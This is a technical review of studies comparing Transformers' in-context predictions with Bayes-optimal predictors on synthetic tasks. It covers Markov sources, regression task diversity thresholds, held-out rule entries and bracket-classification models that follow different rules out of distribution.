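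- In a **product source**, each token stands for a pair of values, and each half of the pair follows its own independent chain. A table called the encoding assigns a token to each pair. One version has 8 × 8 pairs and a fixed encoding. Another has 2 × 8 pairs and a new, hidden encoding for every sequence.
- In a **uniform-base source**, the 64 rows have only their depth in common.
- In a **shared-base source**, one hidden popularity ranking of the tokens influences every row, so what follows one token is informative about what follows another.
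- In a **pooled source**, each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token families, and the model has to infer which.

On new sequences of the kind used in training, the largest models came within about 0.01 bits per token of the Bayes predictor. Feder and Urbanke then ran four more tests. For each test, they derived the Bayes predictor's behaviour from the training family and prior alone. Only the first two, permuted labels and changed matrices, used sources outside that family.

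In the permuted-label test, a model trained on product sources with the fixed encoding predicts sequences in which the 64 labels have been randomly reassigned. Relabelling leaves the source just as predictable, but the two halves of each label no longer follow independent chains. The Bayes predictor still fits two independent chains, because its prior contains nothing else.

A small case shows why more data cannot repair this. Suppose that the next pair is always (1, 1) or (2, 2), each half the time. The best separate forecasts give 1 and 2 equal probability in each half, so all four combinations get a probability of 1/4. The loss is 2 bits, although the true distribution's loss is only 1 bit. In general, if (U, V) is the current pair and (U′, V′) the next one, the regret approaches

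H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H is the entropy of the next value given the current one. The first two terms are the loss of the best separate forecasts, and the last is the loss of the best joint forecast.

For chains of depth four, this limit is 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens from the relabelled source, the Bayes predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the Transformer's was 2.309. With the labels in their usual places, the Transformer's regret was only 0.066 bits. Relabelling therefore made its predictions much worse, and they were bad in almost exactly the same way as the Bayes predictor's.

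At depth one the regrets are even closer, at 1.039 bits for the Bayes predictor and 1.040 for the Transformer, but this is weak evidence because a predictor that gave all 64 tokens equal probability would have a regret of about 1.045 bits. At depth four that uniform predictor would have a regret of about 2.89 bits, so the match there is stronger evidence. Feder and Urbanke also compared the forecasts directly. After 1,024 tokens, the KL divergence between the Bayes predictor's and the Transformer's forecasts was below 0.005 bits in every such test, so the two agree on individual predictions as well as on average.

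The Transformer and the Bayes predictor agreed less closely early in the sequence. After 32 tokens, the two-layer Transformer's regret at depth four was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's. Larger models reduced this gap by about 70%.

In the second test, the source starts as an ordinary product source, but after 256 tokens one or both halves switch to a newly drawn transition matrix. The Bayes predictor's regret is the sum of the regrets for the two halves, so two new matrices should add twice as much regret as one. At depth four and 1,024 tokens, one new matrix added about 0.173 bits to the Transformer's regret. Doubling this predicts 0.345 bits for two, and the measured value was 0.350.

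That comparison uses the Transformer's own result for one matrix, and Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two halves separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. The doubling is evidence that the model kept the factorisation it learned in training. The total regrets in the table below are better evidence that its forecasts resembled the Bayes predictor's.

| Test source | Tokens seen | Bayes predictor's regret (bits) | Transformer's regret (bits) |
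|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.4 | 256 | 0.151 | 0.130 |
| Coin that changes from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses | 256 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
| Product source, permuted labels | 1,024 | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Product source, one new matrix | 1,024 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Product source, two new matrices | 1,024 | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Ordinary product source, for comparison | 1,024 | 0.062 | 0.066 |

The product sources in the table have depth four, and the Transformer has two layers.

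The other two tests check whether the models use shared structure as the training family warrants. One measures predictions made when the current token appears for the first time, so the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base family, the other rows still provide information. At depth one, after 64 tokens, the Bayes predictor's loss is 0.799 bits lower than that of an equal-probability forecast, and the Transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. In the uniform-base family, the other rows provide no information about which tokens are more likely, so the Bayes predictor gives every token equal probability. The Transformer's loss was within about 0.0005 bits of that forecast's.

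The last test concerns copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the sequence. To measure how much copying helps, Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of models, one on ordinary shared-base sequences and the other on sequences whose tokens after the first were shuffled. The second model could learn how frequent each token is but not what tends to follow it. At depth 0, where token order carries no information, the model trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, it had an advantage of 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 in the corresponding Bayesian calculation.

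These experiments cover only synthetic sources, sequences of at most 64 tokens and models of up to 26 million parameters, and some of the baselines are based on one training run. Feder and Urbanke expect that wrong assumptions would also make a language model predict less well on unfamiliar text, however long the prompt, but they did not test this.

### Training distributions that let the Bayes predictor adapt

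The Bayes predictor for the two coins does badly on a fair coin because its prior has no coin with a bias near 1/2. A model that predicted like a Bayesian with a broad enough prior would handle new sources. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) work out how broad the prior has to be for a classical problem called Poisson empirical Bayes.

Suppose an insurer knows how many claims each of n customers made last year and wants to estimate each customer's underlying claim rate. Each customer's number of claims follows a Poisson distribution with that rate as its mean. The rates follow a distribution G₀ across customers that the insurer does not know.

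If f(x) is the probability that a customer makes x claims, the best estimate for someone with x claims is

(x + 1) × f(x + 1) / f(x)

For example, if 10% of customers make two claims and 4% make three, the best estimate for those with two claims is 3 × 0.04 / 0.10 = 1.2. The formula depends on G₀ only through the distribution of claim counts, so an estimator that gets this distribution nearly right will do well even if it is based on the wrong G₀.

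Cannella and colleagues study a simple way to generate training data. For each batch, they draw k possible rates uniformly between 0 and a maximum A and give them random weights, which defines a distribution G of rates. They then draw n customers' rates from G, draw a claim count for each customer, and train a Transformer to recover the rates from the counts. The Bayes predictor for this training distribution averages over all the distributions G that could have produced the counts.

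They prove that this Bayes predictor works for every G₀ between 0 and A, whatever its shape. Its regret, here the extra mean squared error compared with an estimator that is given G₀, is at most a constant times

log³ n / (n (log log n)²)

provided that k grows in proportion to log n / log log n. In the worst case, no method can improve on the order of (log n / log log n)² / n, so the guarantee is within a factor of about log n of the best possible. Cannella and colleagues call a training prior with vanishing regret on every G₀ universal.

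This training scheme produces only distributions with k separate rates, so it gives a smooth G₀ zero probability. But it gives enough probability to distributions whose claim counts look almost the same as those from G₀. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on these distributions, which is called posterior contraction. The theorem extends to any "thick" prior, meaning one that puts enough probability close to every possible G₀. The two-coin prior is far from thick because it covers only two points.

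These theorems are about the exact Bayes predictor. Applying them to a trained Transformer assumes that it computes nearly the same function, which Cannella and colleagues check numerically. They train Transformers on simpler mixtures of 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, for which the exact predictor is easy to compute. The Transformers' estimates differ from the Bayes predictor's by much less than the Bayes predictor's own regret. This supports the assumption on the training distribution, but the guarantee for new distributions requires the approximation to hold on those distributions too.

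In a second experiment, a Transformer trained on batches of 512 counts from the simple scheme had to estimate rates drawn from two other random generators. Its average regret was lower than that of a strong maximum-likelihood method. The model had adapted to different kinds of sources, but low regret alone does not show that it did so in a Bayesian way.

### Longer inputs and discounted evidence

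Cannella and colleagues also derive how their Transformer behaves on inputs longer than those in training. It has no position encodings and no causal mask (which would stop each position from using later ones), so each output depends only on that customer's count and the proportions of the different counts in the whole input. Duplicating the entire input therefore leaves every estimate unchanged, even though a real sample of twice the size would be stronger evidence.

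Suppose that a model of this kind matches the Bayes predictor on 100 tosses of the coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, its odds in favour of the 2/3 coin are 2²⁰. After 600 heads in 1,000, the proportion is the same, so its odds are still 2²⁰, while the correct odds are 2²⁰⁰. The model has in effect raised the likelihood to the power 1/10.

In general, the power is α = n / n_test, the training length divided by the test length, and the result is called a fractional posterior. It has the same form as the tempered inference that Ujváry and colleagues describe, but here the discount follows from the architecture and the training length. For a thick prior, Cannella and colleagues prove that the regret on longer inputs remains small but stops falling at roughly 1/n, whereas the full posterior's regret would fall to roughly 1/n_test.

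Their numerical check roughly matches the derivation. Across several training and test lengths, the Transformer's estimates came nearest to those of a fractional posterior with α at about n / n_test. The Transformer thus departs from the ordinary Bayes predictor according to a known rule. This departure would even help with a fair coin, since for a model trained on 100 tosses and tested on 10,000, a typical lead of 100 heads would count as a lead of one, giving odds of only 2 to 1. The derivation does not carry over directly to GPT-style language models, which have a causal mask and usually some encoding of position.

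### Departures from the Bayes predictor

The Bayes predictor has no forecast for some prompts, such as strings that have zero probability in training. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mészáros and others, trained Transformers to perform implicit Bayesian inference and then tested them on such prompts. The models still generalised compositionally, and the paper tentatively suggests this was because they had learned general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

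Ujváry and colleagues report the same kind of behaviour and conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain it. The scheme based on Solomonoff induction does cover such prompts, but it adds a preference for short programs to the information in the training data. These results can't show that a Transformer departs from the Bayes predictor, because the Bayes predictor gives no prediction for these prompts.

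Two other studies found departures from the Bayes predictor even where it gives a good answer. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on noisy examples from linear functions to predict both the next value and their own uncertainty about it. In training, the noise level was usually close to 1, and the models' uncertainty estimates were close to the Bayes predictor's. The researchers then tested noise levels of around 0.5, 2 and 4.

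In these tests, the Bayes predictor starts with the wrong expectation about the noise level, but its prior gives every positive level some probability density, so it moves to the right one as examples accumulate. The Transformers' estimates differed from the Bayes predictor's when the shift was large. The gap was smaller for smaller shifts and for models trained on more tasks (65,536 instead of 4,096). Liu and colleagues conclude that near-optimal predictions in distribution do not show that a Transformer performs Bayesian inference under such shifts.

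The Bayes predictor in this comparison, however, assumes that tasks come from a continuous distribution, while the Transformers saw a fixed pool. The exact training optimum gives weight only to the tasks in that pool, none of which is likely to have a noise level near 4. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the Transformers are close to the Bayes predictor for the pool they were trained on, which would also explain why a larger pool helped.

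In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) generated new tasks throughout training instead of drawing them from a fixed pool. Each prompt has 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions, from two groups centred at k − μ and k + μ, and the model has to classify a new point x. The unit vector μ separates the groups, while the shift k is a nuisance parameter that moves both groups together. When μ and k are known, the best rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable x is under each group. Here the test reduces to checking the sign of μ·(x − k).

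In training, each coordinate of k had a standard deviation of 3, and the model classified 78.3% of new points correctly. When Chaudhry and Gadkari raised the standard deviation to 9, accuracy fell to about 64%, and the correlation between the model's scores and the true log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

The model's accuracy was about six points below the 84.6% scored by an oracle that is given μ and k. Most of this gap appears to come from information that was not in the prompt, rather than from poor training. No predictor that sees only 32 examples can know μ exactly. With about 16 examples per group, the estimate of μ has a squared error of about 16/32 = 0.5, compared with a squared length of 1 for μ. A classifier that makes the best use of this estimate is right about 79% of the time. By this calculation, the model's accuracy was within about a point of the best achievable.

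The same calculation shows that the Bayes predictor's accuracy would stay at about 79% under the larger shift, because the 32 examples determine k so precisely that the prior on k has almost no effect. The Transformer's accuracy falls to 64%, so it does not predict as the Bayes predictor for its own training distribution would.

### What separates agreement from departure?

The size of the input numbers may be part of the answer. Permuting labels or changing a matrix produces new sequences, but the model learned an embedding for every token in training. Tripling the spread of k makes the coordinates about three times as large as usual, and the network has to subtract one large number from another accurately to find a difference of about 1. Higher noise also produces values outside the usual range.

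Feder and Urbanke propose a mechanism that is consistent with this, though they do not test it directly. They suggest that attention collects statistics from the sequence, such as how often each token has followed the current one, and that the feed-forward layers convert these into a forecast. The model learns this conversion only for statistics that occur in training sequences. Permuted labels probably still give statistics within that range, because the training chains had many different depths. A 0.4 coin gives counts that never occurred in training, and on these the Transformer deviated slightly from the Bayes predictor.

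Rarity alone does not predict how far a model departs from Bayesian prediction, though. Under the training prior of Liu and colleagues, noise levels of 0.5 or below and of 4 or above each have a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, yet the Transformers performed better at the low noise levels. The comparison between studies is also confounded, because the experiments that found close agreement used discrete tokens and log loss with freshly drawn sources, whereas the two clearest failures involved continuous inputs. Testing one model on both kinds of shift would help show whether the range of the inputs explains the difference.

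## When do Transformers solve tasks that the training optimum would get wrong?

A Bayes predictor whose prior covers only a fixed set of training tasks can never learn a new one. Some Transformers trained on such a set solve new tasks anyway. In noisy linear regression, where researchers can compute the optimum exactly, they do so only because training does not fully minimise their loss. In other experiments, the training loss does not determine the answer to the new task, or even indirectly determines the correct one.

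### Linear regression from examples

For in-context linear regression, a task is a list w of D weights, and the answer y to an input x is the weighted sum w·x plus random noise. The prompt gives example pairs (x, y) from one hidden task, then a new x whose y the model must predict.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed set of M tasks from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions. Every training prompt used one of these tasks, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. A prompt had 16 pairs, and the model predicted each y from the pairs before it. The researchers then tested the model on the M training tasks and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

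They compared the model with two predictors. The discrete estimator is the Bayes predictor for the M training tasks, so it has the lowest possible training loss. It estimates w as a weighted average of those tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)]

Here σ² is the noise variance, and a training task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. The other predictor is ridge regression:

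ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ordinary least squares with the weights shrunk slightly towards zero. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) prove in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that it is the Bayes predictor when tasks come from the whole normal distribution.

Suppose that D = 1, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² = 0.25. The prompt has examples at x = 1 and x = 2, which happen to have no noise, and the model must predict the answer at x = 3.

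| Task behind the examples | Correct answer | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (a training task) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| w = 0.4 (a new task) | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.14 |

On the new task, the discrete estimator assigns w = 1 about nine million times the probability of w = −1, and assigns no probability to any other value. Ridge regression is nearly right on the new task, though slightly off on the training task.

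Because of the noise, any prompt could occur in training, even one from a new task. A model that reached the exact minimum of the training loss would therefore match the discrete estimator on new tasks and fail there too.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues' main model was an 8-layer Transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings, trained for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step. With up to about 64 training tasks, its loss on those tasks was close to the discrete estimator's, and it did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it did much better than the discrete estimator on new tasks but worse on the training tasks. With tens of thousands of training tasks, it came close to ridge regression on both.

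To test whether more training on the same tasks would pull such a model back towards the discrete estimator, the researchers kept M fixed and raised the number of prompts per step to 512 and then 1,024. For M between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴, the additional prompts moved the model's predictions on training tasks towards the discrete estimator and away from ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, they moved the predictions towards ridge regression, although ridge regression has the higher training loss. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold, and a much longer run of a smaller model did not change that model's own threshold.

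The threshold is the value of M at which the effect of extra data reverses. The model starts to do better than the discrete estimator on new tasks at a much smaller M.

Even 32,768 tasks leave large gaps in an 8-dimensional space. By a rough calculation, using the nearest training task in place of a typical new task adds about 0.9 to the expected squared error, while ridge regression with 15 examples adds only about 0.3. The Transformer therefore can't have come close to ridge regression just by using the nearest training task.

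Raventós and colleagues tested whether the model might store the training tasks imprecisely, which would blur its prior and fill some of the gaps between tasks. They replaced each training task in the discrete estimator with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks. From 2¹³ tasks upwards, the Transformer still beat this blurred estimator. The model also adapted to the distribution that generated the tasks. When the weights came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, the threshold was in the same range, and models above it approached the best predictor for Laplace tasks.

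Several changes to the set-up moved the threshold:

- **Dimension.** The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. It grew about in proportion to the dimension, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.
- **Weight decay.** Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network, lowered the threshold. It also left models above the threshold further from ridge regression.
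- **Depth and width.** A smaller model, with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, had a threshold of about 2^11.5 tasks. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised it. Widening the main model had no visible effect.

A larger model can therefore need more tasks before extra data helps it with new ones.

### Is such a model still near-optimal?

Above the threshold, the model solves new tasks because it has not reached the minimum of its training loss. Whether it is still "near-optimal" depends on how much the two predictors differ on the training tasks.

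Here is a rough calculation of the gap for 2¹⁵ tasks. Picking out one task takes 15 bits of information, and 15 examples supply about 22 bits on average, so the discrete estimator has usually identified the task by the last prediction. Its expected squared error on that prediction is not far above the noise variance of 0.25. Ridge regression still has to estimate eight unknown weights, so its expected error is about 0.55. A model that matches ridge regression therefore has roughly twice the minimum loss on the last prediction, which is not near-optimal.

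Averaging over all 16 predictions obscures most of this gap because large early errors dominate the average. The first prediction has an expected squared error of about 8 for both predictors, and neither can identify the task from only a few examples.

With far more than 2²² tasks, 15 examples would no longer be enough to identify the task, and the two predictors would make nearly the same predictions throughout the prompt. A near-optimal model could then also solve new tasks, but this would be unsurprising because the training optimum would solve them too. Raventós and colleagues tried up to 2²⁰ tasks, which is already close to this point.

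A study that used ridge regression as its only baseline for a model trained on 2¹⁵ tasks might find almost no excess loss and call the model optimal, even though the discrete estimator has a lower training loss. The comparison by Liu and colleagues, which uses a fixed pool of training tasks, has the same problem.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies documents in which every word is drawn independently from the same one of D fixed topics, each a probability distribution over K words. The training optimum identifies the topic and uses its stored word probabilities. The best predictor for a new topic uses word counts instead, giving a word that has appeared c times among t words a probability of (c + 1)/(t + K).

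The counting predictor's loss exceeds the topic's entropy by about (K − 1)/(2t) nats per word (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a vocabulary of K = 32 words and a document of t = 128 words, the excess is about 0.17 bits. On a training topic, the optimum's excess is practically zero after 128 words, so the loss of a model that counts words is still about 0.17 bits per word higher than the optimum's.

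### Why does training stop short of the minimum?

Transformers may solve these tasks because they have too little data to specialise. According to Cagnetta and Christensen, an ideal learner that starts without knowing the topics has an excess loss of about D(K − 1)/(2NT) nats per word after N training documents of T words. Here D(K − 1) is the number of unknown parameters in the topics and NT is the number of training words, so the learner can specialise only when words greatly outnumber unknown parameters. The amount of data needed for the counting rule does not depend on D. When there are many topics, Transformers therefore learn the counting rule first and lose this general solution once they have enough data to specialise.

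A shortage of this kind probably doesn't explain the regression threshold. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the training set specifies 262,144 weights, and the main model was trained on about two billion answers, or nearly 8,000 per weight.

Limited capacity is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. The small regression model has about an eighth as many parameters in its layers as the main one, and its threshold is also about an eighth as high, as we would expect if capacity limited how many tasks each model could store. But widening the main model did not raise its threshold, although the extra capacity should have.

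In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) find evidence for both a limit on storage and a race between solutions. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. A network can memorise the chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the prompt, which also works for new chains. Different circuits carry out the two strategies.

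When there are few chains, the memorising circuit forms first. When the number of chains is above a first threshold, the counting circuit forms first, but the network eventually switches to memorising. The time before this switch grows so steeply as the number of chains approaches a second threshold that Gibson and colleagues infer the network never switches above it. Their analysis suggests that, with that many chains, the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve individual ones. The second threshold is extrapolated, because no finite run can show that a network will never switch.

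Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a regression model trained on M tasks with those of a model that received a new task for every prompt, and measured the training loss of the result. Averaging raised the loss only slightly when M was at least about 2¹³, but raised it a lot when M was smaller. Models trained on many tasks thus seem to settle in the same region of weight space as a model trained on unlimited tasks. This does not explain why training doesn't continue to a lower loss.

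In two analyses of simplified models, better results on new tasks can come with worse results on the training tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that as the number of tasks grows, training error rises and generalisation improves. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two learners on tasks in which the answer depends on only one direction of the input. A more varied set of tasks improved the fixed-feature learner's results on new tasks but reduced its accuracy on the training tasks, while for the learner that adapts its features, it mainly improved results on new tasks. How much accuracy a model loses on its training tasks may therefore depend on how it learns.

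### Training on part of the space

In the experiments with M tasks, the new tasks came from the same region of space as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region out of training. Their tasks are vectors of length one in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. Training used only tasks within an angle φ of a fixed direction, a region called a spherical cap, so φ = 90° gives half the sphere and φ = 180° gives all of it. In the main experiments, each prompt had a new task from the cap and 49 noise-free examples.

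Models trained on tasks from caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. For caps of about 120° or more, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, even for tasks 175° from the centre of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25, this threshold rose to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so these models missed only a small part of it. But the transition also occurred at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%, so coverage alone does not explain it. The angle also did not change between models with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

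With few examples in the prompt, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had learned roughly where w lies.

Goddard and colleagues attribute the models' success on tasks outside the cap to their failure to fit the Bayes predictor. This explanation applies only to the experiments with noise. Without noise, ten examples determine w exactly, so a prompt with 49 examples of a task outside the cap has zero probability in training, and the training loss does not constrain the answer.

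With noise, such prompts are possible and the Bayes predictor is defined on them. Its estimate is an average of tasks inside the cap, so it cannot match a task near the opposite side of the sphere. But these prompts are extremely rare in training. For a task 175° from the centre of a 135° cap, the nearest training task typically makes the 49 answers about 10²⁰ times less probable than the true task does. A model can therefore depart from the Bayes predictor on these prompts, and solve tasks that the predictor would get wrong, with no measurable increase in its training loss. The regression models trained on 2¹⁵ tasks, by contrast, lost accuracy on the training tasks themselves.

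Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the cap's angle and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks solved only the tasks they had seen. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only models trained on enough tasks from a wide cap solved new tasks everywhere. Similar transitions appeared in a classification problem, at about 135°, and for small nonlinear functions, at about 60° or 135° depending on the sampling method.

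### Combining familiar directions

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, by Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives a case in which the training optimum of a restricted model solves new tasks. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In the simplified form that Kwon and colleagues analyse, it predicts

x·Ac, with c = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where x is the new input, A is a matrix that training determines, and n is the number of examples. For standard normal inputs, c approaches w as n grows. To predict well, the model needs Aw = w for the tasks it meets in training.

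Suppose every training task w is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a task such as (0.6, 0.8) never occurs in training. The model still solves this task, because A leaves both (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and therefore leaves any linear combination of them unchanged. Kwon and colleagues prove more generally that if the training tasks come from several subspaces, the optimal model's error falls to the noise variance on any task in the span of those subspaces, meaning any linear combination of the training directions.

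The unrestricted Bayes predictor would use the fact that each training task lies in only one of the subspaces. With very long prompts, this no longer helps on the training tasks, so the linear model is near-optimal there too. The linear model handles the combinations because it cannot represent the finer structure of the training distribution.

Outside the span, the optimal model's expected squared error is

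q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span and θ is the angle between the span and the subspace of test tasks. With q = 10 and θ = 30°, the failure adds 2.5 to the error. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 10 plus noise. GPT-2-style Transformers trained on two five-dimensional subspaces showed the same pattern, with errors near zero inside the span and rising with θ outside it.

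Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but the proof assumes that training tasks have essentially no variation outside the span. If the tasks varied by even a small, fixed amount in every direction, the optimal A would approach the identity matrix as training prompts grew longer, and the model would solve tasks in every direction. The span also can't explain the transition at 120°, because even a narrow cap contains tasks that span the whole space.

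### When the inputs change instead of the tasks

A Transformer can also fail where the training optimum would succeed. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained Transformers on regression tasks from the full normal distribution, with ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero, and then moved the centre of every coordinate to 2 or 4. Ridge regression remains the best predictor after this change because its formula doesn't depend on how the inputs were drawn. The Transformers got worse when the centre was 2 and no longer learned from the examples when it was 4. The models' ranking on familiar inputs did not predict their ranking on shifted ones.

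*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, by Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), derives the error exactly for a single layer of softmax attention. Every training input is one of K perpendicular unit vectors. The model learns to attend to the examples whose inputs match the new input and to copy their answers. At test time, the inputs come from a different set of K perpendicular vectors.

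Deng and colleagues find two cases in which the model does no better than random guessing. In one, the new vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors. In the other, the new vectors span the same space as the training vectors, but the model has to answer for an input that points in the average direction of the training vectors. For example, if the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model fails on an input of (0.71, 0.71), even if the prompt contains an example with that exact input.

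The reason is that all training inputs have the same component along the average direction, so it does not help distinguish them. Changing how strongly attention responds to this component adds the same amount to every attention score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The training loss is therefore the same for a model that responds to the average direction, and could solve the new prompt, as for one that does not respond to it, and in this analysis training produces the latter.

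The linear model therefore generalises to new tasks that lie within the span of its training data, but the softmax model can fail on new inputs that lie within the span of its own. Both results concern single-layer models, and Deng and colleagues prove theirs for an idealised set of inputs.

### Rules with a missing entry

Leaving part of a rule out of training seems a harder test than leaving out some tasks. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer Transformers to predict a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update by the same local rule. In the main test, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the loss wherever it occurred, so the model never received the correct output for that pattern as a target.

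Changing any one cell of a pattern reverses the output, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite output. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour prediction and several other similarity-based methods must fail on the missing pattern. The Transformer learned the missing output in 8 of 80 runs of 50 epochs. It succeeded in 47 of 60 runs of 220 epochs on patterns it had at first failed on.

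The model succeeded because the loss still contained indirect information about the missing output. During training, it predicted four steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong output for the missing pattern therefore caused errors one step later, at cells that did count towards the loss. Gray checked that two steps of visible outputs are enough to determine the hidden ones. Unlike the regression models above the threshold, this model could reach the minimum of its loss and still give the right answer.

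Gray tested how much this indirect signal matters on a different rule, with 8 of its 32 patterns hidden. When the model passed its predicted probabilities from step to step, it averaged 96.7% on the hidden patterns and succeeded in all ten runs. When it rounded its predictions to 0 or 1 at each step, it averaged 65.5% and succeeded once. When it predicted only one step, it averaged 63.1% and never succeeded. Always guessing the more common output would have scored 62.5%.

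A second experiment used ordinary next-token training on chains of two operations, such as a bitwise AND followed by a shift. Gray held out one of the 49 possible pairs at a time. On the four pairs he studied in detail, accuracy averaged between 28% and 73%, compared with at most 18% for the similarity-based baselines. When the model did not have to write out its intermediate steps, accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%. The training data still included each operation from the held-out pair in the same position with six other partners, so the model only had to combine familiar operations. Gray presents the results as proof that small Transformers can recover missing parts of a rule, and leaves open whether large language models do so in ordinary training.

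## Why do models with the same perfect score follow different rules on new inputs?

In Gray's experiments, the loss still contained indirect information about the missing part of the rule. Other training sets fit two rules equally well and contain nothing that favours either. Models trained on such a set can all score perfectly on familiar inputs but disagree on new ones. Which rule a model follows depends on its depth, regularisation, seed and the exact mix of training examples.

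### Two rules for one set of brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained Transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training labels fit two rules. Under the equal-count rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right. The rules therefore disagree only on strings with equal counts and bad nesting. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training and tested the models on 1,000 of them.

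| String | Equal count | Properly nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled valid |
| `(())((` | No | No | Training, labelled invalid |
| `)))()(` | No | No | Training, labelled invalid |
| `())(()` | Yes | No | OOD test only |
| `))(()(` | Yes | No | OOD test only |

The test strings have zero probability under the training distribution, so the loss does not constrain how a model classifies them.

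The training set had 200,000 distinct strings, half of them valid, and each model trained on the set five times. The 270 models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each combination had 15 runs, from five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

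Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of test strings that a model rejects, so a model that follows the equal-count rule scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%. Treating nesting as the correct rule is a convention, since nothing in the training data makes it correct.

When the researchers grouped the models by their answers to the test strings, one cluster followed the equal-count rule and another roughly followed the nesting rule. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every test string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all.

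Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another, not a mixture, but their results only partly support this. They count a model as settled if its OOD accuracy stays at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, until the end of training. Only 53% of the models settled, and the three-layer models' scores were spread widely.

### A third rule that no model used in training

A third cluster contained 18 models that accepted a test string if it started with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. Their OOD accuracy was about 55% because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket.

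These models can't have used the same first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it gives only 75% accuracy there. Every valid string starts with an opening bracket, but so do half of the invalid ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, when it was a quick way to get most answers right. In their account, the network later learned to override the rule on familiar strings, but the override did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. This fits the explanation, because weight decay shrinks weights that no longer help. Many other one-layer models also had an OOD accuracy near 55% at some point during training. The researchers did not isolate the leftover circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

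### Depth, weight decay and seeds

Depth had the clearest effect on which rule a model followed. The table covers 90 models of each depth.

| Layers | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90% | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | Towards equal count |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | Towards nesting |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | Towards equal count |

No one-layer model learned nesting, plausibly because the rule takes two steps. A network has to find the running count of brackets at each position and then check whether any count is negative. The equal-count rule needs only the final count.

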